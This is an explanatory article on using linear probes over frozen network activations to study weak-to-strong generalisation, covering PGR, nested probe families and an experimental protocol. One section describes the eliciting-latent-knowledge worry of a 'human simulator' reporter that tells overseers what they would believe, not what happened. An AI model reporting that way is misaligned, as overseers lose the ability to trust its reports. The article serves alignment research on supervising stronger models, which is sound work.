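# Testbeds built on a frozen network's representations for studying weak supervision and generalisation

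## What is a frozen-representation testbed, and what is it for?

A frozen-representation testbed is an experimental set-up in machine learning for building many small models from one large one. An experimenter takes a trained neural network, keeps its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fixed, and records the internal activations it produces for each input. The experimenter then trains simple classifiers, usually linear, on these activations. Each classifier takes little compute to train, so the experimenter can train many of them and choose how much of the activations each one receives, whose labels it learns from and how many examples it gets.

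One use of such testbeds is to study weak supervision, in which a capable model learns from the labels of a less capable one, errors included. The problem comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers commonly tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training reinforces the outputs that human raters score highly. This method depends on raters who can tell good output from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what would happen once models become too capable for their raters to judge reliably, and proposed an experiment that researchers could already run. A small model plays the role of the human rater, and a large model trained on its labels plays the role of the more capable system. Most of the paper's experiments retrained whole language models,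 but a few, in the appendices, trained only small classifiers on frozen networks.

### Representations and linear probes

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer outputs is the network's representation of the input at that layer, and its entries are called features. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) uses the image networks ViT-B/8, which represents each image as 768 numbers, and ResNet-50, which uses 2,048.

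A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes a representation as its input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, wrote it as softmax(Wh + b), where h is the representation, W is a table of weights with one row for each possible class, and b holds one constant per class. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers because the probes take readings at many places in a network without disturbing it.

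Their probe results on ResNet-50 show why a representation is useful. ResNet-50 had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes. A probe on its first block of layers mislabelled 94% of the validation images, and a probe on its last block mislabelled 31%. Part of that drop comes from the representation growing from 256 numbers to 2,048, but over the last three blocks its length stayed the same and the error still fell from 41% to 31%. The later layers get all their information about a photograph from the earlier ones, so they cannot hold more of it, but they hold it in a form that a linear classifier can use. The same method works on language models. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding software vulnerabilities, describes probes after each layer that predict simple properties of the input, such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

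Alain and Bengio used probes to examine a network, but in a testbed the probe is itself the model under study. Its most obvious practical advantage over full fine-tuning, which also changes the network's own weights, is speed. The experimenter can run each input through the frozen network once, store the resulting vector, and reuse it in every later training run. A probe that sorts ViT-B/8 representations into 1,000 classes has 769,000 adjustable numbers, less than 1% of the 85 million in the network. Burns and colleagues found probe experiments "much faster and easier to run" than fine-tuning and used them to try out methods, datasets and ideas. Two of the methods in their paper gave positive results on probes before being added to the main experiments.

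Probe training is also easier to repeat. Alain and Bengio point out that it is a convex problem with the usual loss function, so it can't get stuck in an inferior local minimum. Two laboratories with the same vectors, labels and settings will reach the same minimum loss if both train to convergence. Many experiments stop earlier, so their results also depend on the details of training. Caron and colleagues warn that accuracy varied widely between runs when they changed the learning rate, the size of each training step. A gap of about a point between two probes may therefore reflect the training settings more than the features.

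The mathematics is simpler too. If the probe minimises squared error plus a penalty of strength λ on large weights, the best weights have an exact formula:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

X holds the stored vectors, one per row, I is the identity matrix, and y holds the labels. The formula is linear in y, so if the labels are the truth plus a supervisor's errors, the probe's weights are the sum of those it would have learned from the truth alone and those it would have learned from the errors alone. One can therefore calculate exactly how much of the errors the probe has learned. Classifiers trained with the softmax loss have no such closed formula, but their training problem is still convex. Full fine-tuning of a deep network generally has neither a closed formula nor convexity.

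### The weak-to-strong experiment

The experiment of Burns and colleagues has three steps.

1. Train the weak supervisor. For the language tasks, the researchers fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels for half of a dataset and recorded its predictions on the other half. Those predictions are the weak labels.
2. Train the strong student. A larger pretrained model learns the task from the weak labels, mistakes and all.
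3. Train the strong ceiling. The same large model learns from correct labels instead, which gives an estimate of how well it could have done under faultless supervision.

If the student scores higher on the true task than its supervisor, weak-to-strong generalisation has taken place. To measure how much, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (ceiling score − supervisor score)

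A PGR of 0 means the student does only as well as its supervisor, a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels, and a negative PGR means it does worse than its supervisor. Computing PGR requires correct labels, both for the ceiling and for the final test. The experimenter has these labels, but people supervising a model on work they can't check don't.

PGR doesn't show how the student reached its score, so it is useful to measure agreement too, which is the share of test inputs on which the student and supervisor give the same answer. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Student A gives the supervisor's answer on 65 of those 70 and on 15 of the 30 that the supervisor got wrong, so it scores 80 and its agreement is 80%. Student B gives the supervisor's answer on 60 of the 70 and on 10 of the 30, so it also scores 80, but its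 agreement is 70%. If both students have the same ceiling, they also have the same PGR, even though A copied half of the supervisor's errors and B copied only a third.

A perfect student would agree with this supervisor on exactly 70 questions, so agreement above the supervisor's accuracy suggests the student has copied errors. Burns and colleagues found that when students simply trained on the weak labels, agreement was consistently high and in many cases noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. Weak-to-strong generalisation and imitation of mistakes occurred in the same students.

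The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language datasets, all recast as yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. Students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% in some cases where supervisor and student were close in size. Students did worst on reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies a human rater will prefer. They usually recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

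These figures date from 2023 and describe models that are now long outdated, but the basic effect has been found elsewhere. The interpretability team at EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, later reported consistent weak-to-strong generalisation across 21 language datasets with two openly available models, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B. The poor result on reward modelling is the more troubling of the 2023 findings, because reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the reward model to represent human judgement.

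### A complete small experiment

In one of the appendix experiments, the supervisor is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students are linear probes on networks pretrained with DINO, a method from Caron and colleagues. DINO gives two copies of a network differently cropped and distorted views of the same image and trains one copy to match the other's output. The other copy's weights are a running average of the first's. Networks pretrained this way have never received a classification label. Language models are a less clean case because their pretraining text may well contain questions like those in the test, along with the answers.

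Burns and colleagues had AlexNet label images from the ImageNet validation set. They trained probes on 40,000 of the images and tested them on the other 10,000. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. A probe on frozen ViT-B/8 features reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels, which is the ceiling, and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. The probe trained on AlexNet's labels therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points over AlexNet, or 41.5%. Burns and colleagues also did this with a DINO-trained ResNet-50.

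| Frozen network | Features | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/8 | 768 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |

The ResNet-50 student has a higher PGR than the ViT-B/8 student but lower accuracy. It improved on AlexNet by only 4.1 points, but its ceiling was just 7.1 points above AlexNet, so this small gain recovered more than half of the gap. A small gap also makes PGR more sensitive to sampling error. With 10,000 test images, that error is about half a point of accuracy, which changes PGR by 7 percentage points for the ResNet-50 student and by less than 3 for the ViT-B/8 student.

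The ceiling depends on the experimenter's choices. Caron and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the same two kinds of frozen network using ImageNet's standard procedure, with far more than 40,000 labelled images, and reached 80.1% with ViT-B/8 and 75.3% with ResNet-50. If these figures replace the ceilings in the table, PGR falls to about 32% for ViT-B/8 and 22% for ResNet-50, which reverses their order. That comparison would be unfair because the students had only 40,000 examples to learn from, and Burns and colleagues were right to give student and ceiling the same amount of data. But because PGR depends on the training set as well as the student and supervisor, PGRs from different experiments are hard to compare.

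The fragility is plainer in an even smaller experiment from *Getting started with AI alignment research*, a beginner's guide on LessWrong that explains how to run OpenAI's published code on a single rented graphics card. The guide reports accuracies of 65.0% for GPT-2 and 69.9% for the larger GPT-2 Medium when each was fine-tuned on correct labels. GPT-2 Medium trained on GPT-2's labels got 65.5%, a PGR of about 10%. A change of half a point in that last accuracy would have either reduced the PGR to zero or doubled it, so one run of this kind cannot establish that any generalisation took place.

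### The student that copies its supervisor

The student is trained on inputs and the supervisor's answers, with no indication of which answers are correct. At least two rules could account for those answers. The correct rule for the task fits all the labels except the supervisor's mistakes, while the rule "give the answer that the supervisor would give" fits the mistakes as well.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, worked out this worry for human supervisors. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and contains a model that predicts what a security camera will show after a given series of actions. Some series end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a doctored camera, but the video still looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the model must somehow take the tampering into account, so it contains information about the tampering. The designers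 add a second output, a "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, and train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence.

Training might produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" reports what happened according to the model's internal representation. A "human simulator" reports what a person who watched the video would conclude. If the human labels are correct, both give the same answers on the training cases, so the training loss is the same for both. Their answers differ when the system finds a trick that no person would notice, because the human simulator then wrongly reports that the diamond is safe. If the human labels contain a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because only the human simulator reproduces the mistake.

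Christiano and colleagues focus mostly on the case where the labels contain no mistakes, which they already find hard. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's report on a later contest for solutions, describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict, and a counterexample to it. A human simulator could use the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would think possible, which would make its answers hard to predict too. Weak-to-strong experiments start from a harder case, in which the labels contain many mistakes and each one rewards the student for simulating its supervisor.

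How far that pressure can push a student depends on simulatability, which is how well the student can reproduce the supervisor's predictions, including the errors. Burns and colleagues note that if the student can reproduce them perfectly, simply fitting the weak labels with unlimited data gives perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. If it can't, there will be some errors it never reproduces, however long it trains, and it may do better on the true task as a result.

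*Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a forum essay that shares the OpenAI paper's title, gives a reason to doubt that a large model can always simulate a small one. In its example, a weak model is undecided between a coin that always lands heads and a coin that always lands tails. Labels sampled from it one at a time look like the tosses of a fair coin. A stronger model might include both of those hypotheses and many others but not a fair coin, in which case it could not match the labels. The essay still predicts that the student will end up imitating the weak model once it is strong enough and has enough data, but leaves both thresholds to be determined by experiment.

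Pretrained language models are poorly suited to that experiment. Burns and colleagues found, to their surprise, that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, despite their greater capacity. The larger models may have had no convenient way to express a small model's mistakes, or they may have had one that the training was too short to bring out. The experimenter did not design either model's internal features and cannot adjust simulatability while holding everything else fixed. The AlexNet experiment has the same limitation, even though its student is frozen. AlexNet computes its answers from the pixels with its own weights, so there may be no linear function of 768 DINO features that reproduces its mistakes.

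With a frozen representation, the experimenter can make the supervisor a probe on some of the network's features and the student a probe on all of them. This ensures that the student can represent every function the supervisor can. Whether the student ends up copying the supervisor then depends on the data and the training, both of which the experimenter controls.

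## How is a family of weak and strong models built from one frozen network?

In an appendix to their paper, Burns and colleagues built a family of probes that differ only in how many features they take as input. They used SciQ, a dataset of science questions, each paired with a proposed answer. The task is to decide whether the answer is correct.

### The truncated-feature construction

The researchers ran the examples through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and stored its activations in an n × d matrix X, with one row per example and one column per feature. The features come from the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer of a language model takes as input and adds to.

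M_k is a linear probe that sees only the first k columns of X. It is a logistic regression, the two-class form of a softmax probe, and it gives each example a score:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_k x_k + b

The probability that the answer is correct is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a positive score s means "correct" and a negative one means "incorrect". Setting k = d gives the ordinary probe on the whole representation.

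A supervisor with a small k learns from correct labels on 10,000 examples and then labels the other 13,000. A student that sees more of the features learns from the supervisor's labels. These labels are hard, meaning each is 0 or 1, whereas students in the paper's main language experiments received the supervisor's probabilities.

Burns and colleagues also made two other kinds of labels for comparison. For the first, they randomly flipped enough of the correct answers to bring the accuracy down to that of the M_k supervisors. These errors have no pattern for a student to learn. For the second, they randomly flipped some of M_300's labels, which mixes learnable errors with unlearnable ones.

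### Why the larger model can always copy the smaller one

Take any supervisor M_k, with weights w₁ to w_k and constant b, and any student M_K with K at least as large as k. Give the student the supervisor's constant and its k weights, and set the student's other K − k weights to zero. The student's score is then

w₁x₁ + … + w_k x_k + 0·x_(k+1) + … + 0·x_K + b = s(x)

This holds for every input, including those outside the training set. Equal scores mean equal probabilities and the same decision boundary, so the student reproduces all of the supervisor's hard labels, including the wrong ones. The larger model can therefore represent every function that the smaller one can, which is what it means for the family to be nested.

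This still holds with a penalty on large weights. The extra zeros add nothing to the sum of squared weights, so the copy has the same penalty as the original.

The proof shows that a perfect copy exists, but training may not find it. Whether it does depends heavily on the kind of label. If the student received the supervisor's probabilities, each probability p could be converted back into a score, log(p/(1 − p)), and each score would give one linear equation in the student's d weights and one constant. As long as no feature is a linear combination of the others, d + 1 varied examples are enough to solve for the supervisor's weights exactly. If d is below 13,000, an unpenalised student trained to convergence would therefore become a perfect copy of its supervisor.

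Hard labels carry much less information because they show only which side of the boundary each example is on, and many boundaries divide a finite set of points in the same way. A student could match all 13,000 labels and still disagree with its supervisor about a new question. If some set of weights reproduces every label, the training problem also has no best solution without a penalty, because doubling the weights and the constant always makes the predictions more confident and lowers the loss. The penalty, or the point at which training stops, therefore determines which boundary the student learns.

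Nesting doesn't guarantee that the larger model is more accurate. With correct labels, it can always reach a training loss at least as low as the smaller model's, but it has more weights to estimate from the same examples and may do worse on new ones. An experimenter therefore has to measure whether the "strong" model is stronger. Nesting also doesn't guarantee that the student can represent the correct labelling. The correctness of an answer about science need not be a linear function of any network's activations, so even a probe on all d features will usually make mistakes when trained on correct labels.

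### What k does not control

The supervisor gets only the first k features, and the order of the features is arbitrary. Swapping features 5 and 700 throughout a language model, along with all the weights that read or write them, would not change the model's output for any input. Nothing in ordinary training puts the important features first.

Unlike reordering, a rotation R replaces each feature with a weighted mixture of all the original features. It preserves distances and angles. A probe on all d features can undo the rotation completely, because the weights Rw applied to Rx give the same scores as w applied to x. Rw and w also have the same norm, so the usual penalty on squared weights is the same for both. A probe truncated to the first k features can't undo the rotation, because the first k mixtures contain different information from the first k original features.

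Two features are enough to show the effect. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and let the correct label be "yes" when x₁ is positive. A supervisor given only the first feature, x₁, can be right every time. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the first feature is (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and the best supervisor given only this feature is right 75% of the time. After a rotation of 90 degrees, the first feature is x₂, and the supervisor is right only 50% of the time. A student given both features can be right every time in all three cases.

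Rotating by 45 degrees in the opposite direction makes the first feature (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which also gives a supervisor with 75% accuracy. Both supervisors fail only when x₂ is larger than x₁ in absolute value. In those cases, the supervisor that uses the sum fails if x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, and the one that uses the difference fails if they have the same sign. The two supervisors therefore never make a mistake on the same input, even though they have the same k and accuracy.

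A result from one ordering of the features describes only one set of errors. Repeating the experiment with many random orderings or rotations addresses this, and it takes little compute when the vectors are stored. Changing k causes a similar problem, because it affects both how many errors there are and which inputs they occur on.

### Giving the features a meaningful order

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the stored vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Rotating the features beforehand doesn't change these components, apart from their signs and any ties. To find the part of a representation that matters for generalisation, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, keep every component whose variance is at least a chosen fraction of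 the largest. An experimenter can also use the components to build a nested family of models, by training probes on the first k components for several values of k.

This order reflects variance, which may have little to do with the task. For example, question length could vary widely across SciQ without helping to judge the answer. The method also takes a lot of computation for very long vectors. When Xue and colleagues worked with activations from all layers of a language model, they instead kept the individual coordinates with the highest variance, a choice that does depend on how the activation space is rotated.

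Penalising the weights has a similar effect to keeping only the leading components. In regression with squared error and a penalty of strength λ, the fitted weight along a component with variance v is v/(v + λ) times its unpenalised value. Weights therefore barely change where v is much larger than λ, and shrink almost to zero where v is much smaller. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the penalty as a soft form of truncation for this reason. A supervisor limited to a few components and one trained with a strong penalty can thus be weak in much the same way.

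Another option is to use a network whose own training gave the features an order. Kusupati and colleagues (2022), in *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, train a network so that the first m features form a usable representation by themselves, for several values of m. The name refers to Russian nesting dolls. Each length m has its own linear classifier W⁽ᵐ⁾, and for one example with representation z and label y the training loss is

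L = Σ ω_m · loss(W⁽ᵐ⁾z₁:ₘ, y)

where the sum runs over the chosen lengths, z₁:ₘ is the first m features and ω_m is the importance of length m. The earliest features appear in every term, so training favours putting widely useful information there. Doubling the length each time from 2 to 2,048 requires only 11 terms, and Kusupati and colleagues found that lengths between the chosen ones also gave accurate representations.

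*Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (2026) uses a version of Matryoshka learning with a single shared classifier, whose first m columns are used for a prefix of length m. Because the loss depends on prefixes, rotating the features after training would generally raise it. Training has therefore singled out, or "privileged", particular axes, so truncating the vector is no longer arbitrary.

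Shuffling or reversing the features before truncation is an easy way to test whether their order matters. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) used both controls on ordinary Matryoshka models trained for search, and found across three encoders that the structure of the prefixes tracks depth in a taxonomy of concepts. If short prefixes hold mainly the broad categories, a supervisor trained on one would tend to miss fine distinctions. Such errors are closer to a poorly informed person's mistakes than random label flips are. The paper also describes work by Hanley and Durumeric, who trained embeddings of news articles to hold different levels of similarity in different ranges of features. That method could let an experimenter choose in advance which distinctions a short prefix leaves out.

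Matryoshka models are widely used, so a testbed can start from an existing one. If a network wasn't trained this way, a sparse autoencoder can add an order afterwards. This small network rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains nested dictionaries of increasing size together, and each has to reconstruct the activations on its own. Probes on the first k dictionary features would form a nested family, and the original network would stay frozen. Because the reconstruction is imperfect, probes on the full dictionary may have a lower performance ceiling than probes on the original activations.

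### Random projections and random-feature models

An experimenter can make every feature a random mixture of the original features instead of looking for a good order. Each new feature is u·φ(x), where φ(x) is the frozen representation and u is a vector of random weights. The number of mixtures sets the strength of the model. A supervisor with few mixtures can't separate the information it needs from everything else in each mixture.

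The family is nested if the student keeps its supervisor's mixtures and adds more. If the student draws its own mixtures, it can copy any supervisor once it has d independent ones, because these are enough to recover all d original features. With fewer than d, it generally can't copy its supervisor exactly.

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, study this linear model and a nonlinear relative that needs no pretrained network. The nonlinear version is a random-feature model, a two-layer network that computes

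f(x) = Σ wᵢ · max(0, uᵢ·x)

The vectors uᵢ are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. In one simulation the inputs had 32 dimensions, the supervisors had between 16 and 256 units, and the student had 16,384. The student's units were drawn separately from the supervisor's. A student of finite width may therefore be unable to copy its supervisor exactly, but a wide one can come close. Medvedev and colleagues rely on early stopping to keep the student from copying its supervisor this closely.

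They also give the supervisor unlimited correct labels, so all of its error comes from having too few features. Dong and colleagues study nearly the opposite case, in which supervisors have features good enough for the task but learn from a small set of noisy labels, so most of the error comes from random variation in the training data. An M_k supervisor makes both kinds of error, since it lacks features and has only 10,000 examples. A supervisor that lacks a feature will tend to make the same mistakes after retraining on new examples, while mistakes caused by a small sample will change. Theorems about one kind of error may not apply to the other.

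### Noisy copies, different layers and different networks

In the constructions so far, the stronger model generally has more features. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) instead varies how close a representation is to the one that defines the correct answers. It starts with a randomly initialised five-layer reference network that turns 8 input numbers into 16 features. Each task is a random linear function of those features, so the correct answer for any input is known exactly.

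The student's representation comes from a copy of the reference network with random noise added to every weight, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The supervisor's comes from a copy with a noise standard deviation of 0.05. Both representations have 16 features, but the supervisor's are more distorted. For each of 100 tasks, the supervisor learns a linear function from 2,000 correct labels, and the student learns from the supervisor's labels on 2,000 new inputs.

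If the student's representation is the reference network itself, without noise, then some linear function of its features is guaranteed to give exactly the correct answer. Charikar and colleagues call this the realisable case and use it in their main theorem. They tested this case with a supervisor whose representation came from training a two-layer network on other tasks.

They also trained an eight-layer network for the student in the same way, with ten tasks and 2,000 examples of each. When they cut this to five tasks with 250 examples each, the two-layer network learned the better representation, and the student did worse than its supervisor despite its larger network.

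Probes at different layers of a single network give another family. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) trains a probe at every layer of a language model and at every saved stage of its pretraining, using the activations of the last token (a word or piece of a word) in the input. The paper uses these probes to measure how well a linear classifier can separate the classes, but probes from early layers or stages could also supervise students from later ones. The probes are not nested, because a later layer transforms the features nonlinearly and may discard something that an earlier probe relied on.

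Using pairs of separately trained networks gives the least control over how the weak and strong models differ, but makes the differences most realistic. Dong and colleagues used five sizes of ResNet as supervisors for a probe on CLIP, a network trained on captioned images. The task was to estimate people's ages from 20,000 photographs of faces. Xue and colleagues made 150 supervisors from small transformers to predict properties of molecules. The transformers came in three widths, and each was pretrained for between 1 and 50 epochs (passes through the data). The student was always a probe on MolBERT, a larger network trained on the same kind of data.

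Any of these pairs becomes nested if the student takes both representations, joined end to end, as input. The student can then copy the supervisor by giving zero weight to its original features. To measure the effect of being able to copy, one can train two students on the same weak labels, one on the joined vectors and one on the original features alone. Each student needs its own ceiling, because the joined vectors also contain extra information about the task.

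### Measuring how much two representations share

In a synthetic experiment, Dong and colleagues directly set how many features the student and supervisor share. The student sees coordinates 1 to 100 of a long random vector, and the supervisor sees 200 consecutive coordinates. For an overlap of 10, the supervisor sees coordinates 91 to 290, and for an overlap of 90, it sees 11 to 210. The strong student has half as many features as its supervisor, but its features describe the task slightly more accurately.

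The overlap is much harder to determine for real networks because the features of two networks have no common axes. Dong and colleagues used a random rotation to align CLIP with the ResNets, but the resulting overlap is a poor measure of shared content. If the rotation is independent of the features, the expected overlap is d_s × d_w / D whether the networks detect the same things or entirely different ones. Here d_s and d_w are the numbers of dimensions that each network effectively uses, and D is the larger of the two total feature counts. The synthetic experiment avoids this problem because both models use coordinates of the same vector.

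Comparing the models' outputs on the same inputs avoids it too. Xue and colleagues compute, for each representation, the matrix

P = (K/n)(K/n + βI)⁻¹

K contains the inner product of every pair of the n stored vectors, and β is the penalty strength. Multiplying P by a list of n labels gives the predictions of a penalised linear regression on those inputs. If P_s is the student's matrix and P_w is the supervisor's, P_s(I − P_w) picks out what the student can learn and the supervisor can't.

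Reversing the roles of student and supervisor gives a test of whether the student can copy the supervisor. The product (I − P_s)P_w picks out what the supervisor can express and the student can't. This product is close to zero in a nested family with almost no penalty. The test needs more inputs than the student has features, because otherwise the student may be able to fit any labels.

| Construction | What the experimenter sets | Nested? | Can the student express the correct answer? |
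|---|---|---|---|
| First k features | Number of features | Yes | As far as a probe on its features can |
| Leading principal components | Number of components or variance cut-off | Yes | Possibly not, if low-variance components matter |
| Matryoshka prefixes | Prefix length | Yes | As far as a probe on its prefix can |
| Random projections | Number of mixtures | If the student keeps the supervisor's mixtures or has d independent ones | With d independent mixtures, as far as the full probe can |
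| Random-feature models | Number of units | If the student keeps the supervisor's units; otherwise approximately, at large width | Increasingly well with width, for suitable tasks |
| Noisy copies of a reference network | Amount of noise in each copy | Generally no | Exactly, if the student's copy has no noise |
| Different layers | Depth or stage of pretraining | Generally no | Depends on the layer |
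| Two frozen networks | Choice of pair | Generally no | Depends on the student's network |

Matryoshka prefixes and random rotations of M_k seem the most useful of these for studying imitation. Both guarantee that the student can copy, and the prefixes' errors may also be somewhat meaningful. Noisy copies are better for testing theorems because the experimenter knows the correct function.

### A protocol for running the experiment

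The following procedure uses M_k on a yes-or-no task, but most of it applies to the other families too.

1. **Separate the data.** Use different examples to train the supervisor, train the student, choose settings and run the final test. With about 25,000 examples, 10,000 could go to the supervisor and 10,000 to the student, with the rest divided between validation and testing. Compute any scaling or principal components from training inputs only.

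2. **Draw several feature orders.** Repeat the experiment with at least ten random rotations and new data splits. Changing only the random starting weights adds little, because a penalised logistic regression has a single best solution. Dong and colleagues averaged over 40 runs in their synthetic experiments and 10 on photographs.

3. **Train supervisors of several sizes.** Record each one's accuracy on correct labels, then retrain it on a fresh labelled sample. The errors that persist are more likely to come from missing features.

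4. **Match the accuracy of different label sets.** If a supervisor has accuracy a and each of its labels flips with probability p, the new accuracy is a − p(2a − 1). To bring an 80% supervisor down to 70%, p should be one in six. About 17 of every 100 labels are then errors that the supervisor made itself, and about 13 are random. For comparison, use a smaller M_k with 70% accuracy, which makes no random flips, and correct labels with 30% flipped, which have only random errors.

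5. **Train a ceiling for every student.** Use the same features, inputs and search over settings as for the student. Dong and colleagues also give their ceiling the supervisor's labelled examples, which raises the bar. They add another useful control, a strong model trained directly on the supervisor's small labelled set. If this model beats the student, the weak labels were not worth using.

6. **Sweep the penalty.** Try strengths that differ by factors of ten, from almost none to enough to harm the ceiling, and report the whole curve. The M_k experiment of Burns and colleagues used the default logistic regression in scikit-learn, a Python library. That default adds up the loss over all examples while the penalty stays fixed, so the penalty has less effect on a larger dataset. Its effect also depends on the scale of the features.

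7. **Choose settings with weak labels only.** In their other probe experiments on language tasks, Burns and colleagues stopped training according to agreement with weak labels on a validation set. They describe stopping according to correct labels as cheating. In their fine-tuning experiments on language tasks, it raised PGR by about 10 percentage points over stopping on weak labels.

8. **Report agreement separately where the supervisor is right and where it is wrong.** Accuracy and PGR should appear alongside both figures.

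Together with the supervisor's accuracy, the two agreement figures determine the student's. Let a be the supervisor's accuracy on the test set, r the student's agreement with it where it is right, and q the student's agreement with it where it is wrong. On a yes-or-no task, disagreeing with a wrong answer means being right, so

student accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − q)

Suppose a is 70%, r is 95% and q is 60%. The student loses 3.5 points by rejecting correct labels and gains 12 by rejecting wrong ones, which brings its accuracy to 78.5%. The formula no longer holds with more than two classes, because the student can reject a wrong label and choose another wrong one.

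Measuring these figures requires a larger test set than measuring accuracy alone. With 2,000 test questions, this supervisor is wrong on only 600, so q has a standard error of 2 percentage points. Two students whose values of q differ by 3 points could easily rank in the opposite order on another test set.

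## What does a student learn when it can, or cannot, copy its supervisor's errors?

In Burns and colleagues' SciQ experiment, students learned from the labels of the truncated probes M_k, from correct labels with random flips, or from M_300's labels with random flips.

### Learnable errors and random errors

Students of the M_k supervisors were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors well above the supervisors' accuracy, so they had copied some of their errors. Students trained on randomly flipped labels became substantially more accurate than those labels. When trained on the noisy M_300 labels, a student that saw every feature was about as accurate as M_300, because it learned to ignore the random flips but kept M_300's own mistakes.

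The randomly flipped labels were as accurate as the M_k labels, and the students used the same features, so the difference in results must come from which examples were mislabelled. Comparing two naturally occurring supervisors would give weaker evidence, because they would differ in many other ways. However, the experiment covers only one dataset, one frozen network and one order of the features.

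A short calculation shows why random flips do so little lasting damage. Suppose that "yes" is correct with probability q for a certain kind of question, and that each label flips with probability p. The share of "yes" labels for such questions is then

(1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = p + (1 − 2p)q

If p is below one half, this share is above one half exactly when q is. The more common label is still more likely to be correct, so a flexible student with enough examples will make the same decisions it would have made with correct labels. A linear probe can only approximate these shares, but it benefits from the same averaging.

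The flips slow learning down. When the flip probability p is 30%, the difference in the share of "yes" labels between two kinds of question shrinks to 40% of its original size. Measuring a difference 40% as large takes at least 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many examples. By this rough estimate, 13,000 such labels are worth no more than about 2,000 correct ones.

M_k's errors don't average out in this way, because M_k always gives the same answer to the same question. More examples only show its decision boundary more precisely. In the noisy M_300 labels, the more likely label for each question is M_300's answer, right or wrong, and the student learned to give that answer.

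Students of M_k still disagreed with their supervisors on some test questions, even though they could represent their supervisors exactly. Burns and colleagues attribute this to the finite training set and the light penalty on large weights, which can leave the student's boundary slightly different from the supervisor's. A small shift changes only the answers to questions near the boundary. If the supervisor's probabilities are well calibrated, the supervisor is right on only about half of those questions, so a student that disagrees with it there loses about as many correct answers as it gains. This would explain how agreement can fall short of 100% without accuracy rising much.

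### How agreement limits accuracy

On a yes-or-no task, a student's accuracy can't differ from its supervisor's by more than the share of questions on which they disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supervisor is 70% accurate, the ceiling is 90% and agreement is 95%. The student then disagrees with the supervisor on 5 of every 100 questions. Its accuracy can range from 65%, if the supervisor was right on all 5, to 75%, if the supervisor was wrong on all 5. PGR therefore lies between −0.25 and 0.25, so no training method can recover more than a quarter of the gap while agreement stays this high.

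If the 30% of wrong labels are random flips and the student is 90% accurate, the student agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time. This is below the 70% of labels that are correct, even though the student has recovered the whole gap.

For a mixture of the two, suppose M_300 is 80% accurate and we flip one in six of its labels, which lowers the labels' accuracy to 70%. A student that copies M_300 exactly is 80% accurate and agrees with 83% of the noisy labels.

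| Labels, all 70% correct | Student accuracy | Agreement with labels | PGR with a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a supervisor that the student nearly copies | 65–75% | 95% | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| From M_300 at 80% accuracy, plus random flips | 80% | 83% | 0.5 |
| Correct labels with random flips | 90% | 66% | 1 |

The student trained on the noisy M_300 labels has a PGR of 0.5 without correcting any of M_300's mistakes. People are often inconsistent as well as wrong, so a student trained on human labels could also reach a respectable PGR by averaging out the inconsistency while keeping every systematic error. To detect this, an experimenter can measure the supervisor's accuracy without the noise and compare the student's accuracy with it.

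To discourage imitation, Burns and colleagues added noise to the weak labels in their language-model experiments. The students reproduced the weak labels less well, especially early in training, but their final performance did not improve.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Most real errors are neither as easy for the student to copy as those of M_k nor as unpredictable as random flips. To study other patterns, Burns and colleagues started from the correct labels of their language datasets and flipped enough of them to match the accuracy of a real weak model. They chose which labels to flip in five ways:

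- at random
- on the longest prompts
- on the shortest prompts
- on the examples where the strong ceiling was least confident
- on the examples that the strong ceiling got right with the most confidence

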